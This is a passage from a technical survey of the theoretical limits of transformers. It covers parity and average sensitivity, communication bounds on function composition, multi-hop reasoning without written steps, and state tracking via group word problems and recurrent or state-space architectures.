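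Hahn's bound applies equally to a much easier task, reporting the first bit of a string. Chiang and Cholak trained transformers on this task with strings of about 10 bits. On strings of 1,000 bits, the transformers did hardly better than guessing, because the first bit received a smaller share of the attention. Multiplying the attention scores by log n, where n is the string length, solved the problem. No such simple remedy exists for parity, so something other than Hahn's bound must explain why parity is harder.

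### Average sensitivity and sharp minima

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proposed average sensitivity as the difference. The sensitivity s(x, f) of a function f at a string x is the number of bits whose flip changes f(x). The average sensitivity is the mean over all strings of length n:

as_n(f) = 2^(−n) Σ_x s(x, f)

On three-bit strings, parity has an average sensitivity of 3, and the first-bit function has an average sensitivity of 1. Majority has sensitivity 2 at the six mixed strings and 0 at 000 and 111, so its average is 1.5. As the string length n increases, average sensitivity grows as n for parity and as √n for majority, and stays at 1 for the first-bit function.

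Hahn and Rofin proved that a transformer with H heads per layer can compute f only if

C · E[B(x)²] ≥ as_n(f) / √(n log n) − H/n

Here C grows exponentially with the size of the weights, and B(x) measures how strongly the normalisation steps together amplify differences on input x. The right-hand side doesn't grow for majority or the first bit, but for parity it grows almost as fast as √n, so longer strings require larger weights or stronger amplification.

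Small parameter changes can sharply reduce strong amplification. If the entries of a vector have a standard deviation of 0.001, normalisation multiplies them by 1,000. A random change of about 0.01 to the biases just before this step raises the standard deviation to about 0.01, which reduces the factor to about 100. The changed network is then less sensitive than parity requires, and a function with much lower average sensitivity than parity must disagree with it on a large share of strings.

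The main theorem turns this into a statement about sharpness, the mean squared change in the output when a random nudge of size ρ hits the weights. For outputs of +1 and −1 and vectors more than 12 times as wide as the network is deep, it says that

lim (ρ → 0) lim inf (n → ∞) sharpness ≥ lim inf as_n(f)/n − (a term that shrinks exponentially with width)

For parity, the right-hand side is close to 1, which is the error of a network that answers 0 to every string. Any nudge to the weights, however small, ruins the network on long enough strings. Weights that compute parity therefore lie in a minimum of the loss that narrows without limit as strings get longer. A training run that ends close to this minimum still fails at some length.

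To test this, Hahn and Rofin trained two-layer transformers separately for each length from 4 to 30, ten times per function, and kept the runs that converged. The table gives the increase in sharpness they measured per additional bit.

| Function | Average sensitivity at 29 bits | Increase in sharpness per bit |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 29 | 0.050 |
| Majority | 4.3 | 0.0018 |
| First bit | 1 | 0.000064 |
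| Mean of the bits | 0.03 | no significant change |

At about 30 bits, the sharpness for parity had already reached the theoretical value of 1. In runs on 25-bit strings, sharpness rose at the same moment that the loss suddenly dropped. When a network instead wrote out the running parity token by token, sharpness stayed low even at around 300 bits.

The preference for low sensitivity also affects how networks label strings they have not seen. Hahn and Rofin labelled all 1,024 strings of ten bits with a random function and trained networks on 128, 256 or 512 of them. The networks labelled the rest with a function less sensitive than the original, and the effect was stronger for smaller training sets. The theorem, however, is about infinitely long inputs, covers only transformers in which every position can attend to the whole string, and describes the shape of the loss rather than how training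 proceeds.

Hahn and Rofin also give a simple argument against using circuit classes to predict what transformers will learn. A string has an odd number of 1s exactly when, for more than half of its 1s, more than half of all the 1s lie at or before that position. With three 1s, this holds for the second and third, which is more than half of them. With four, it holds for the third and fourth, which is only half. Parity is therefore a majority of majorities, and transformers easily learn to take majorities and compare positions, but not to combine them in this way. TC0 and other typical circuit classes allow such combinations, so any of them that contains the simpler operations also contains parity. Average sensitivity distinguishes parity from a single majority, because each majority contributes a factor of √n and the two together give n.

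### The volume of weights that compute parity

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, asked how much of the weight space computes a given function. They require a margin of ξ, so the output must be at least ξ for "yes" and at most −ξ for "no". Flipping an input bit that changes the answer must therefore move the output by at least 2ξ. But when ε is positive and the weights are bounded, flipping one bit of an input of length n can move the output by at most K/n, for some constant K. The network can therefore compute only constant functions once n exceeds K/(2ξ).

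This rules out too much, since transformers do learn majority and the first bit. They can do so because K grows exponentially with the size of the weights, so the critical length may be far beyond any that people use.

Kövér and colleagues studied the case ε = 0 for networks that are wide enough relative to their depth. They proved that if the weights are drawn at random, then with probability 1 the network has, at every sufficiently large length, many strings on which no single bit flip changes the answer. Every bit flip changes parity, so the set of weights that compute parity at all lengths has zero volume. For majority, about 84 per cent of 101-bit strings are unaffected by any single flip, and Kövér and colleagues conjecture that the set of weights that compute majority has positive volume.

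They also trained transformers with two to six layers on 10,000 strings of 100 bits. Every network trained on majority or the first bit learned it perfectly, while those trained on parity failed. The zero-volume theorem applies to the first bit as well, because flipping that bit always changes the answer, so volume in the limit of long strings can't explain why networks learned the first bit but not parity at 100 bits. Average sensitivity explains the difference better, since it is 1 for the first bit and 100 for parity. Training also doesn't draw weights at random, although Kövér and colleagues cite theoretical work that links a function's volume to how well networks generalise to it.

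### Two ways to repair the account

An optimality account with TC0 as its constraint set predicts zero loss on parity. Replacing TC0 with F, the exact set of functions that the architecture can compute, would barely change this prediction, because Chiang and Cholak's network computes parity given suitable position codes. The network has to resolve numbers as small as 1/n², which takes about 2 log₂ n bits, or 20 bits at n = 1,000. Log precision allows this. Coarse arithmetic doesn't explain why training already fails on strings of length 100. Constant precision rules out parity on long enough strings, but even 11 significant bits are enough to count far past 100.

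We can therefore shrink the constraint set, which keeps the explanation in its original form, or add facts about training. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that theorists often bound the size of the weights, or how fast the output can change, to exclude pathological behaviour. Let F_B be the set of functions the network can compute with weights no larger than B and a fixed positive ε. On long parity strings, the best function in F_B has a loss close to that of a coin toss, so poor performance is the best achievable under these constraints.

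But the architecture doesn't determine B. If we read B off the trained network, we treat a result of training as a constraint, and if we choose it to fit the failure, the explanation is circular. F_B also predicts a slightly different failure from the one observed. Chiang and Cholak's network has bounded weights and a loss just below chance, so the best function in F_B must do at least slightly better than chance. In their experiments, training did not find even this weak solution.

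A cap on sharpness would work better as a constraint, since it excludes parity at long lengths and keeps majority and the first bit. But the architecture allows sharp settings of the weights, and Hahn and Rofin's networks reached them at 30 bits, so the cap would describe what training tends to find. We could instead penalize sharpness, as Wurgaft and colleagues did with complexity, but then someone has to estimate how large the penalty should be. Theorists can also look for a smaller class of functions that excludes parity, such as the functions expressible in the counting language C-RASP.

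The other repair keeps F as the architecture defines it and explains separately why training misses the optimum. *Rational Transductors* (Mohri, 2026) attributes the failure to a missing inductive bias rather than a lack of capacity, and adds a component that updates a state at each token. This repair fits the evidence on parity better, because the architecture can express parity but training fails to reach it. However, optimality then no longer explains the failure.

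It also becomes too easy to credit every success to the optimum and blame every failure on training. To avoid this, the theorist has to say in advance which functions training will find. Average sensitivity helps because we can compute it from the task before training. But it gives only a ranking, and no theorem yet predicts the length at which training on parity will begin to fail.

Length generalisation raises a further difficulty, even when training succeeds. Suppose a network trained on strings of up to 30 bits learns parity perfectly at those lengths but fails at 100 bits. The training loss did not depend on longer strings, so every function in F that agrees with parity up to 30 bits is a constrained optimum for that data, whatever it outputs on 100-bit strings. The network has reached one of these optima, but the account cannot determine which one without facts about training.

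## Function composition and bounds at a given width and depth

To find the birthday of a person's mother, we have to identify the mother and then look up her birthday. This is an example of function composition. If g maps each person to their mother and f maps each person to their birthday, the answer for person x is f(g(x)). The domain size n is the number of people each function covers. Theorists have proved limits on composition that depend on a transformer's width and number of layers, whereas TC0 allows any constant depth and any polynomial size.

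*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) studies prompts that spell out both functions. Each prompt lists the n values of g in sentences such as "the mother of John is Helen", lists the n values of f in another part, and ends with a question about one person x. The network has to give the answer at the position of x.

### What one attention layer can pass on

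The vector at that position contains the name x, so a head there can attend to the sentence about x's mother. It can't pick out the sentence about her birthday, because her name is still elsewhere in the prompt. All heads in a layer attend at the same time, so one head can't use what another retrieves to choose where to attend.

Peng and colleagues turned this into a game for three people. Faye knows f, Grace knows g, and Xavier must compute f(g(x)). All three know x. Faye and Grace may send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace can send g(x), but Faye doesn't know which value of f Xavier will need, so her message has to cover all of them. With n = 4, there are 4⁴ = 256 possible functions f, and Faye needs 8 bits to tell them apart. If she sends only 7 bits, at least two functions share a message. They differ on some input, and when g(x) is that input, Xavier can't tell which answer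 is right. In general, Faye needs n log₂ n bits.

The three players can use an attention layer to play the game. They write the prompt together, and the output of one head at the position of x is then

y = (F + G + X) / (F′ + G′ + X′)

Here F is the weighted sum of the vectors from Faye's part of the prompt, and F′ is the sum of their weights before normalisation. The other letters are the same sums over Grace's and Xavier's parts. Faye can compute F and F′ by herself, because these weights depend only on x and her tokens. If a head outputs d numbers of p bits each, she sends (d + 1)p bits per head, or H(d + 1)p bits for H heads. Xavier combines the sums and applies the rest of the layer.

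Therefore, if H(d + 1)p < n log n, no setting of the weights makes the layer answer every prompt correctly. The theorem also shows that when R = n log n − H(d + 1)p bits are missing, the probability of a wrong answer, averaged over random functions and queries, is at least R / (3n log n).

The proof limits only the information that attention moves between positions, and it allows any computation at a single position. It also depends little on the choice of the function g. Peng and colleagues give the example of a prompt that lists many birthplaces and ends with the question of where Einstein was born. Answering takes only one lookup, but the answer is due at the last token, which is not Einstein's name, so an attention head there can't yet search for the right sentence.

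### The threshold for a layer of realistic size

A model with about eight billion parameters typically has 32 heads of dimension 128. With 16-bit numbers, Faye's message has 32 × 129 × 16 = 66,048 bits, and n log n exceeds this once n reaches 5,335. With 32-bit sums, the threshold rises to about 9,950, and with 128 heads and 16-bit numbers it is about 18,600. A prompt with n = 5,335 has more than 10,000 sentences, or perhaps 75,000 tokens, which fits in current context windows.

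Just above the threshold, the guaranteed error is close to zero. At n = 10,000 with the 66,048-bit layer, R is 66,829 and the theorem guarantees an error of 17 per cent. This formula can never give more than one third, even for a layer that passes on nothing at all. The proof supports a stronger figure, because it rests on Fano's inequality, which relates the error δ to the missing information:

h(δ) + δ log n ≥ R/n

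where h(δ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability δ. Solving this for n = 10,000 gives an error of at least 43 per cent. Faye could also spend her whole message on the first 4,970 values of f and leave Xavier to guess the rest, which gives an error of about 50 per cent. The best possible error for a message of this length therefore lies between 43 and 50 per cent.

A real layer would probably do much worse, because Faye may use the best code available, while a head can only output a weighted sum of its vectors. Peng and colleagues say that bounds of this kind often greatly overestimate what the agents they describe can do.

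A second layer removes the obstacle, because the first layer can copy the mother's name to the position of x and the second can use it to find her birthday. Deployed language models all have many layers, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. For deeper networks, Peng and colleagues relied on the conjecture that logarithmic memory, which is enough to compute a forward pass, is too little for some problems, such as deciding whether a series of permitted steps leads from a given start to a given goal. This is again an asymptotic statement about a class.

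### One more layer than the network has

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first unconditional bound for decoder-only transformers (in which no position can attend to later text) with any fixed number of layers. In their task, sequential function composition, the prompt lists the functions in the reverse of the order in which the network must apply them.

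Suppose we want to know who ran a person's employer in a given year. The prompt first lists the chief executive of every company in every year, then each person's employer, then the person, and finally the year, where the answer is due. Three layers can solve this:

1. The position of the person attends to the list of employers and retrieves the company.
2. The position of the year copies the company from the position of the person.
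3. The position of the year now has both the company and the year, and retrieves the chief executive.

It would save a layer if each entry in the list of employers could look up the right chief executive in advance. But those entries come before the year in the prompt and cannot attend to it, so each would have to carry the names for all years at once. The full task has L functions, and every step after the first needs another piece of information from the end of the prompt:

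i₁ = z₁(i₀), and i_(ℓ+1) = z_(ℓ+1)(w_ℓ, i_ℓ) for ℓ = 1, …, L − 1

Here i₀ is the starting value, z₁ to z_L are the functions, and w₁ to w_(L−1) make up the query. Chen and colleagues proved that no L-layer decoder can solve the task for prompts of length n if

Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

With L + 1 layers, a constant number of heads and vectors whose size grows as a power of log n are enough. Adding one layer therefore reduces the required width from a power of the prompt length n to a power of log n.

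The proof uses a communication game with more players, each holding one piece of the prompt, and one round for each layer. In a round, every player sends all of their information to the players with earlier pieces. Each recipient replies with at most 2Hdp bits per token the sender holds, then forgets the message. The forgetting represents the rule that an earlier position can't use later text.

Chen and colleagues track a large set of possible contents for the early pieces that the later players cannot yet tell apart. In each round, they fix the replies to keep as many of these contents as possible. A b-bit reply can shrink the set by at most a factor of 2^b, and the functions nearer the beginning of the prompt are so much larger that many versions remain. After L rounds, at least two remaining versions of the last function to be applied have led to the same messages but require different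 answers.

The argument does not depend on any unproven conjecture because it counts only the bits that move between positions and uses the fact that information flows only from earlier positions to later ones. Encoders, in which every position attends to the whole prompt, can solve the task with about log L layers. A comparable bound for encoders would imply circuit lower bounds against TC0 far stronger than any theorists can prove.

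The theorem, however, gives no limit for any prompt that a person could write. The exponent is 1/16 for one layer, 1/256 for two and 1/4,096 for three. With Hdp = 65,536, the one-layer case applies only to prompts of at least 2^256 tokens, or about 10^77, and the two-layer case starts at about 10^1233. These high thresholds may reflect a weakness of the proof rather than a fact about transformers, since the direct argument for one layer gave a threshold of a few thousand entries.

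Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues (2026) use the bound in *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* to compare transformers with quantum circuits. They describe their task as a variant of repeated indexing, in which each step reads a table at the address that the previous step produced. They modified it so that quantum circuits of depth about log log n, followed by one AND gate, can solve it, while a decoder of constant depth still needs a width Hdp that grows as a power of n. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves a tighter bottleneck for an idealised class of transformers, in which the second half of a prompt of length 2N can use only about log N bits of information from the first half.

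### Lookups that combine in parallel

A chain of lookups needs far fewer layers when the steps don't depend on information at the end of the prompt. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) studies a task called k-hop induction. For one hop, the network finds the previous occurrence of the current token and reports the token that followed it. The string baebcabebdea ends in a. The previous a was followed by b, so the one-hop answer is b. The b before that one was followed by c, so the two-hop answer is c.

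The network can double the number of hops it has followed at each layer, so it doesn't need a separate layer for each hop. Once every position has found the place one hop away, it can read the pointer stored there to find the place two hops away. Repeating this gives four hops, then eight. Sanford and colleagues proved that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough for k hops, with one head per layer and vectors of constant length, so six layers are enough for sixteen hops.

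Sanford and colleagues' proof that a transformer's depth must grow as log k to solve k-hop induction rests on a conjecture about computers that each hold a small part of a large graph and exchange messages in rounds. The conjecture is that these computers need about log N rounds to tell a single ring of N nodes from two rings of N/2 nodes. The proof shows that they can simulate each transformer layer in a constant number of rounds, so a much shallower transformer for k-hop induction would refute the conjecture. The result covers values of k that grow as a power of the input length, up to its square root, and transformers whose width grows more slowly than k.

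Sanford and colleagues then trained transformers with two to six layers on strings of 100 tokens, using between 0 and 16 hops. Four-layer models performed well up to 4 hops, five-layer models up to 8, and six-layer models up to 16. The attention patterns also resembled the intermediate pointers in the construction, which suggests that training found a similar solution. They say that the change in performance coincides with the formula. But under the exact formula, five layers are enough for up to 15 hops and four for up to 7, so the trained networks may have done somewhat worse than the construction when the number of hops was between powers of two.

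Sanford and colleagues proved, without relying on a conjecture, that recurrent networks need either k layers or a width of at least order N/k⁶ for the same task. This limit differs from the one for transformers, so the two architectures have different constrained optima even with the same data and loss.

### Width and depth in an optimality account

The one-layer theorem yields what an optimality explanation needs from its constraint set, a minimum loss for a network of known size. After Faye's message has arrived, at least R/n bits of uncertainty about the answer remain. No predictor can have an average cross-entropy below the uncertainty that remains, so for random functions every setting of the weights satisfies

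loss on the answer ≥ log n − H(d + 1)p/n

For the 66,048-bit layer and n = 10,000, this is 6.7 bits, compared with 13.3 bits for a blind guess. A theorist can calculate this figure before training from the number of heads, their dimension and the number format, but cannot derive such a figure from membership in TC0.

Bounds for a specific depth also predict how behaviour should differ between networks. Four-layer and six-layer transformers both lie in TC0, but only the six-layer one should be able to solve k-hop induction at 16 hops. Training results matched this prediction, whereas for parity, training failed to find solutions that transformers can express. This is good evidence that depth limits trained networks on k-hop induction, but it doesn't prove that they reached the constrained optimum. The six-layer threshold comes from the best known construction, and the conditional lower bound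 establishes only how fast the required depth grows with the number of hops, so a four-layer solution could still exist.

### Multi-hop questions without written reasoning

Researchers test composition in language models with multi-hop questions, which require several facts in sequence. A model can often solve these by writing out the intermediate answers, so the relevant tests require an immediate answer. *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) distinguishes open-book questions, which include the facts, from closed-book questions, which the model must answer using facts recalled from training. The theorems above concern only open-book questions.

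A model can answer a closed-book question correctly without doing the reasoning the question is meant to test. For example, when asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model might answer "United States" because her name and the country often appear together in its training text, or because it is a common answer. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore removed questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

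In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026), Greenblatt wrote questions that chain together facts that rarely occur together, such as a person's age at death and the element with that atomic number. Always giving the most common answer scores below 5 per cent. Greenblatt also tried adding filler tokens, the numbers from 1 to 300, after the question, which gives the model extra positions but no intermediate result.

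| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

The much older GPT-4 answered 9.7 per cent of two-hop and 3.9 per cent of three-hop questions correctly, and every model was at or near chance on four hops. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7 per cent of the single hops correctly, and 96.8 per cent of the full questions when it could reason in writing, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the low scores. The figures for Gemini are less certain because its reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt discarded responses that contained reasoning and put the chance of a large overestimate from hidden reasoning at a bit less than 10 per cent.

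Later in 2026, Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* compared two OpenAI models on 24 new prompts, with at least 20 runs each and no reasoning tokens. Several prompts started from a city whose airport bears an inventor's name. The model had to count the letters in that inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number. These prompts identified the city in increasingly indirect ways.

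| How the prompt identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100% | 30% |
| As the last capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as Ulm's longest river | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The difference between 70 and 62 per cent is four answers out of 50 and could be chance, but the overall decline is clear. Subramani puts the limit at roughly four to five hops for Astra and two to three for Sol, but notes that the comparison was not systematic.

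### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

The communication bounds can't explain these closed-book failures. They limit how much information attention can move from the prompt to the answer, and attention doesn't have to move a fact that is stored in the weights. Both proofs also allow the feedforward part to compute any function at a single position, so one position could map a person's name directly to their mother's birthday.

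Experiments that keep the network fixed also suggest that the limit is storage. Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 the relevant facts as tables in the prompt and repeated the problem. The model then correctly answered all two- and three-hop questions and more than 75 per cent of four-hop questions, although its four-hop accuracy from memory had been near chance. A table of all 118 elements needs only about 800 bits in Faye's message, so these tables were also far too small for the one-layer bound to matter. The tabular version is easier in another way, since it requires only exact string matching.

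Whether a model can combine two facts also depends on how it learned them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with one learned in ordinary training. Each model's width and depth were the same in both cases, so they can't account for the difference.

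Models can also fail open-book questions that are far too small for any bound to rule out. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models of up to eight billion parameters on a question that followed six short statements. Three statements gave people's birth years, and the other three each said that another person was born in the same year as one of the first three people. The model had to give the birth year of one of these other people. No model reliably beat the 33 per cent expected from guessing, although the largest transformers reached about 50 per cent when the prompt contained no other text. With three people, n log n is less than five bits, and two layers are enough for the two lookups, so the limit, as with parity, lies in what training finds.

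Depth may still matter for facts in the weights, because a forward pass goes through the layers in order. Suppose the mother's name appears only after layer 20, but the network stores her birthday in layer 15. The network then has both facts but can't combine them. This would fit the earlier research that *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews, in which models often retrieved the intermediate entity correctly but didn't use it in their higher layers. Greenblatt also found that models were better at adding several recalled numbers, which they can look up in parallel, than at following a chain of the same length, though the difference was smaller than Greenblatt had expected.

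Astra offers a partial test of this explanation. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes the change as recurrent depth, where a model runs some of its layers more than once. Raschka's *OpenAI Astra looped transformers* notes that repeating layers adds computation before the next token just as ordinary layers do, so each repetition counts towards depth. Subramani suggests that looping helps by giving the model several chances to retrieve facts from early layers. In the example above, a second pass through layer 15 would find the birthday.

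Depth alone seems too small a change to explain Astra's improvement over GPT-4. According to *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* (2026), the task length at which Astra succeeds half the time without written reasoning is about seven times GPT-4's. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki puts Astra's computational depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's, so task length could at most have doubled if it grew in proportion to depth. OpenAI attributes the gain to a more intelligent model rather than to recurrence. Subramani objects that some specific mechanism must still allow the extra retrievals.

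## State tracking and the depth it needs

State tracking means working out the state of something after a series of changes. Readers do it when characters in a story exchange objects, and programmers do it when they trace the values of variables. Each state depends on the one before, so the obvious method is to apply the changes in order, which takes one step per change. A network with a fixed number of layers needs a shortcut, and whether one exists depends on how the changes combine.

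### The word problem of a group

A group is a set of changes that we can undo and combine. Making one change after another always has the same effect as some single change in the set, which we call their product. The word problem of a group is to compute the product of a sequence of changes from the group.

The group S5 consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) write each rearrangement as a list of destinations. For example, 42315 moves the first object to position 4 and the fourth to position 1, and leaves the others in place. Applied to the cards ABCDE, it gives DBCAE. Applying 12534 next moves the third card to position 5, the fourth to 3 and the fifth to 4, giving DBAEC. The product of the two rearrangements is 32514, since A is now at position 3, B at 2, and so on. Applying them in the opposite order gives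 EBDAC.

Now suppose that the sequence is 42315, 12534, 42315, 12534. There are two general ways to find the result, and a third that works only for some groups:

- **One at a time.** We apply each shuffle to the cards and get DBCAE, DBAEC, EBADC and finally EBDCA. This takes n steps for n shuffles.
- **In a balanced tree.** We first multiply neighbouring shuffles, which gives 32514 for each pair, and then multiply the two results to get 52431. This also takes ABCDE to EBDCA, but in two rounds instead of four steps. In general, the tree needs log₂ n rounds, rounded up. Its intermediate results are shuffles, not orders of the cards.
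- **By counting.** If order makes no difference, we only need to know how often each element occurs. To add n numbers on a clock with 60 positions, we take their sum and then the remainder after dividing by 60, which a TC0 circuit can do at constant depth.

Counting also works for some groups in which order matters. The rearrangements of three objects, for instance, correspond to the turns and flips of an equilateral triangle. A turn after an odd number of flips has the opposite effect, so two rounds of counting are enough for a sequence of any length. The first counts the flips before each turn, and the second adds up the turns, counting each as −1 if it follows an odd number of flips and +1 otherwise. For the sequence turn, flip, turn, turn, flip, turn, the sum is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0 and the number of flips is even, so the triangle is back where it started.

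A group is solvable if it can be broken down in this way into commutative layers, in which the order of combining elements makes no difference. The word problem of every solvable group is in TC0. Every group of rearrangements of up to four objects is solvable. The smallest group that is not solvable is A5, the group of 60 even permutations of five objects (those made from an even number of swaps). S5 contains A5, so it is not solvable either.

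### Barrington's theorem

In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that the word problem of every finite non-solvable group is NC1-complete, meaning that it is in NC1 and that a very simple translation turns any other problem in NC1 into it. The proof represents a truth value by the product of a list of shuffles of five cards. The product leaves every card in place if the value is false, and moves all five around in a single loop if it is true.

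If a list P represents x and a list Q represents y, then "x and y" is represented by P, Q, the inverse of P, and the inverse of Q, in that order. If x is false, P and its inverse do nothing, so Q cancels against its own inverse. If y is false, P cancels in the same way. If both are true, and P and Q have products 23451 and 31524, their inverses have products 51234 and 24153, and the combined list has product 35214. This product also moves all five cards around in a loop, so it can stand for "true". In a commutative group the four parts would always cancel, and in a solvable group they cancel once the construction is nested deeply enough.

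Handling negation takes only a small change to the list. Each level of AND gates makes the list four times as long, so a circuit of depth d becomes a list of about 4^d shuffles. For depth c log₂ n, the length is about n^(2c), which is polynomial in n. A constant-depth circuit with majority gates for A5 would therefore give one for every problem in NC1, so A5 and S5 are outside TC0 unless TC0 equals NC1.

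Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, show that tracking a chess position is as hard as the word problem of S5 when each move gives only its starting and finishing squares. They place a black rook and four black queens on the back row. A sequence of twelve moves, half of them White's, swaps two of these pieces, so following the rook amounts to solving the word problem. Standard chess notation also names the piece that moves, which may make the task easier.

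### Shortcuts to automata

A finite automaton has a fixed set of states and moves between them as it reads each input symbol. Regular languages are the sets of strings that finite automata can recognise. Liu and colleagues call a network a shortcut if it simulates an automaton on T symbols with far fewer than T layers. They proved that the tree gives every automaton a shortcut of depth proportional to log T. If the automaton involves only solvable groups, it also has a constant-depth shortcut, meaning one whose depth doesn't depend on T. All other automata have constant-depth shortcuts only if TC0 equals NC1.

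The constant-depth result uses a 1965 theorem by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes, which breaks an automaton into simple parts. For solvable automata, these parts are counters that wrap around and memory cells that the input can overwrite. The constant depth is not necessarily small, since Liu and colleagues' bound on it grows slightly faster than the square of the number of states. The width their result allows grows exponentially or faster.

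They also trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. For each automaton, including A5 and S5, the best of 20 runs was more than 99 per cent accurate. This doesn't conflict with the theorems, because a tree over 100 symbols has only seven levels.

The shortcuts were brittle, however. On parity, accuracy fell when the share of 1s in the test strings differed from the share in training, while a recurrent network made no errors. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the transformer counts the 1s and then uses a memorised rule for which counts are odd, so it fails on counts that were rare in training. Such counts hardly affect the training loss, so a network with a near-optimal loss can still get them wrong.

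### Which updates a transformer can track

Groups describe only reversible updates. Assigning a new value to a variable erases the old one, so modeling computer programs requires a more general theory. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts updates into four levels, each of which includes the ones before it.

| Update | Example | Circuit class that suffices |
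|---|---|---|
| Set a value once | let x = 4 | AC0 |
| Overwrite a value | x = 4, later x = 2 | AC0 |
| Change a value using itself | x = x + 5, wrapping around at a maximum | TC0 |
| Swap values between variables | x, y = y, x | NC1 |

The study proves that transformers with saturated attention and log precision can track every system on the first three levels. If TC0 differs from NC1, they can't track any others. Together, these results determine the exact constraint set for finite state tracking. They don't carry over directly to real models, because we still don't know exactly where log-precision softmax transformers fall in the hierarchy. With less precision, softmax transformers can't track everything on the second level.

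### Why state-space models share the limit

State-space models are recurrent networks that train almost as fast as transformers. They keep a state vector h and update it with each token x:

h_i = A_i h_(i−1) + B_i x_i

This looks well suited to state tracking, since the state carries over from one token to the next. But the update is linear, so we can write the final state as a sum without any recurrence:

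h_i = Σ_j (A_i · A_(i−1) · … · A_(j+1)) B_j x_j

The difficulty of the computation therefore depends on the products of the matrices A. In the model S4 (not the group of permutations of four objects), A is the same at every step, so each product is a power of one matrix. In Mamba, A depends on the token but is diagonal, so the order of the factors makes no difference. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved that TC0 circuits can compute both kinds of product, so these models can't solve the word problem of S5 at every length unless TC0 equals NC1.

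They also identified two changes that remove the limit. The first applies a nonlinear function at each step, which gives a classical recurrent network that is hard to run in parallel. The second gives each token its own unrestricted matrix. One layer can then track any automaton, and a computer can still multiply the matrices in parallel by grouping them in a tree.

To test this, Merrill and colleagues compared three groups with 60 elements each, so that only their structure differed: A5, addition on a 60-position clock, and A4 × Z5, which is solvable but non-commutative. For each sequence length, they recorded the smallest number of layers that reached 90 per cent accuracy. A classical recurrent network and the model with unrestricted matrices learned all three groups with one layer at every length tested. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer sequences on both non-commutative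 groups.

The A5 result matches the theorems. The A4 × Z5 result is surprising because TC0 contains this word problem. Merrill and colleagues suggested that these architectures may be unable to express a constant-depth solution, or that training may fail to find one. The 2026 hierarchy result favours the second explanation for transformers, since it includes a proof that saturated attention can express every solvable case.

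### Recurrent and hybrid designs that escape it

Several newer designs use matrices that are almost diagonal but can still mix coordinates. DeltaNet, for example, uses A = I − βkkᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and the token determines the unit vector k and the number β. Take k = (1, −1)/√2. With β = 1, the matrix replaces two coordinates by their average, which destroys information. With β = 2, it becomes

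A = [0 1; 1 0]

and swaps them. Whether DeltaNet can compose swaps therefore depends on whether its designers let β go up to 2, an option known as negative eigenvalues.

In *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), Merrill, Li and colleagues tested this option on short programs that repeatedly reassign five variables. A gated version of DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues stayed almost perfectly accurate at every length tested. Without them, its accuracy fell to about 22 per cent after 128 updates, close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing. A transformer also failed quickly as programs got longer.

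Hybrid models, which alternate attention with recurrent layers, can also solve tasks that neither kind of layer can solve alone. One such task is to follow five pointers through a series of swaps and then read the entry in a long list that one of them points to. The recurrent layers track the pointers, and attention finds the entry. With enough padding, these hybrids can solve every problem in NC1. However, Qwen3-Next, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear use recurrent layers without negative eigenvalues, so they don't overcome the limit this way.

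The extra power reduces parallelism only slightly. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, place DeltaNet and a similar design, RWKV-7, in a class thought to be slightly larger than NC1. For contexts of 64,000 to a million tokens, they estimate that these designs increase circuit depth by a factor of about 3, compared with 16 to 20 for classical recurrent networks. Mohri's design, which runs an automaton-like component beside a transformer, also provably covers all regular languages.

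The number of recurrent layers also matters. A5 is also the group of rotations of an icosahedron, so a layer that can rotate a vector in three dimensions can track it. In *Complex KDA*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) designed such a layer and proved that three of them are enough to track any finite group. The best known construction for gated DeltaNet uses four layers.

Training can still fail to find these solutions. The models evaluated in *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) were trained on sequences of 128 permutations, and all had low accuracy on S5 at length 512. In *The Automaton Underneath*, Howe (2026) found that DeltaNet-like models fitted sequences of length 32 perfectly but had a median accuracy of only 20 per cent on S5 at position 512. When Howe removed the term B_i x_i, so that tokens could act only through the matrices, the median rose to 100 per cent. Models other than transformers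 can therefore also fail to learn what they can express, and a small change to the architecture can sometimes fix this.

### Depth that grows with the logarithm of length

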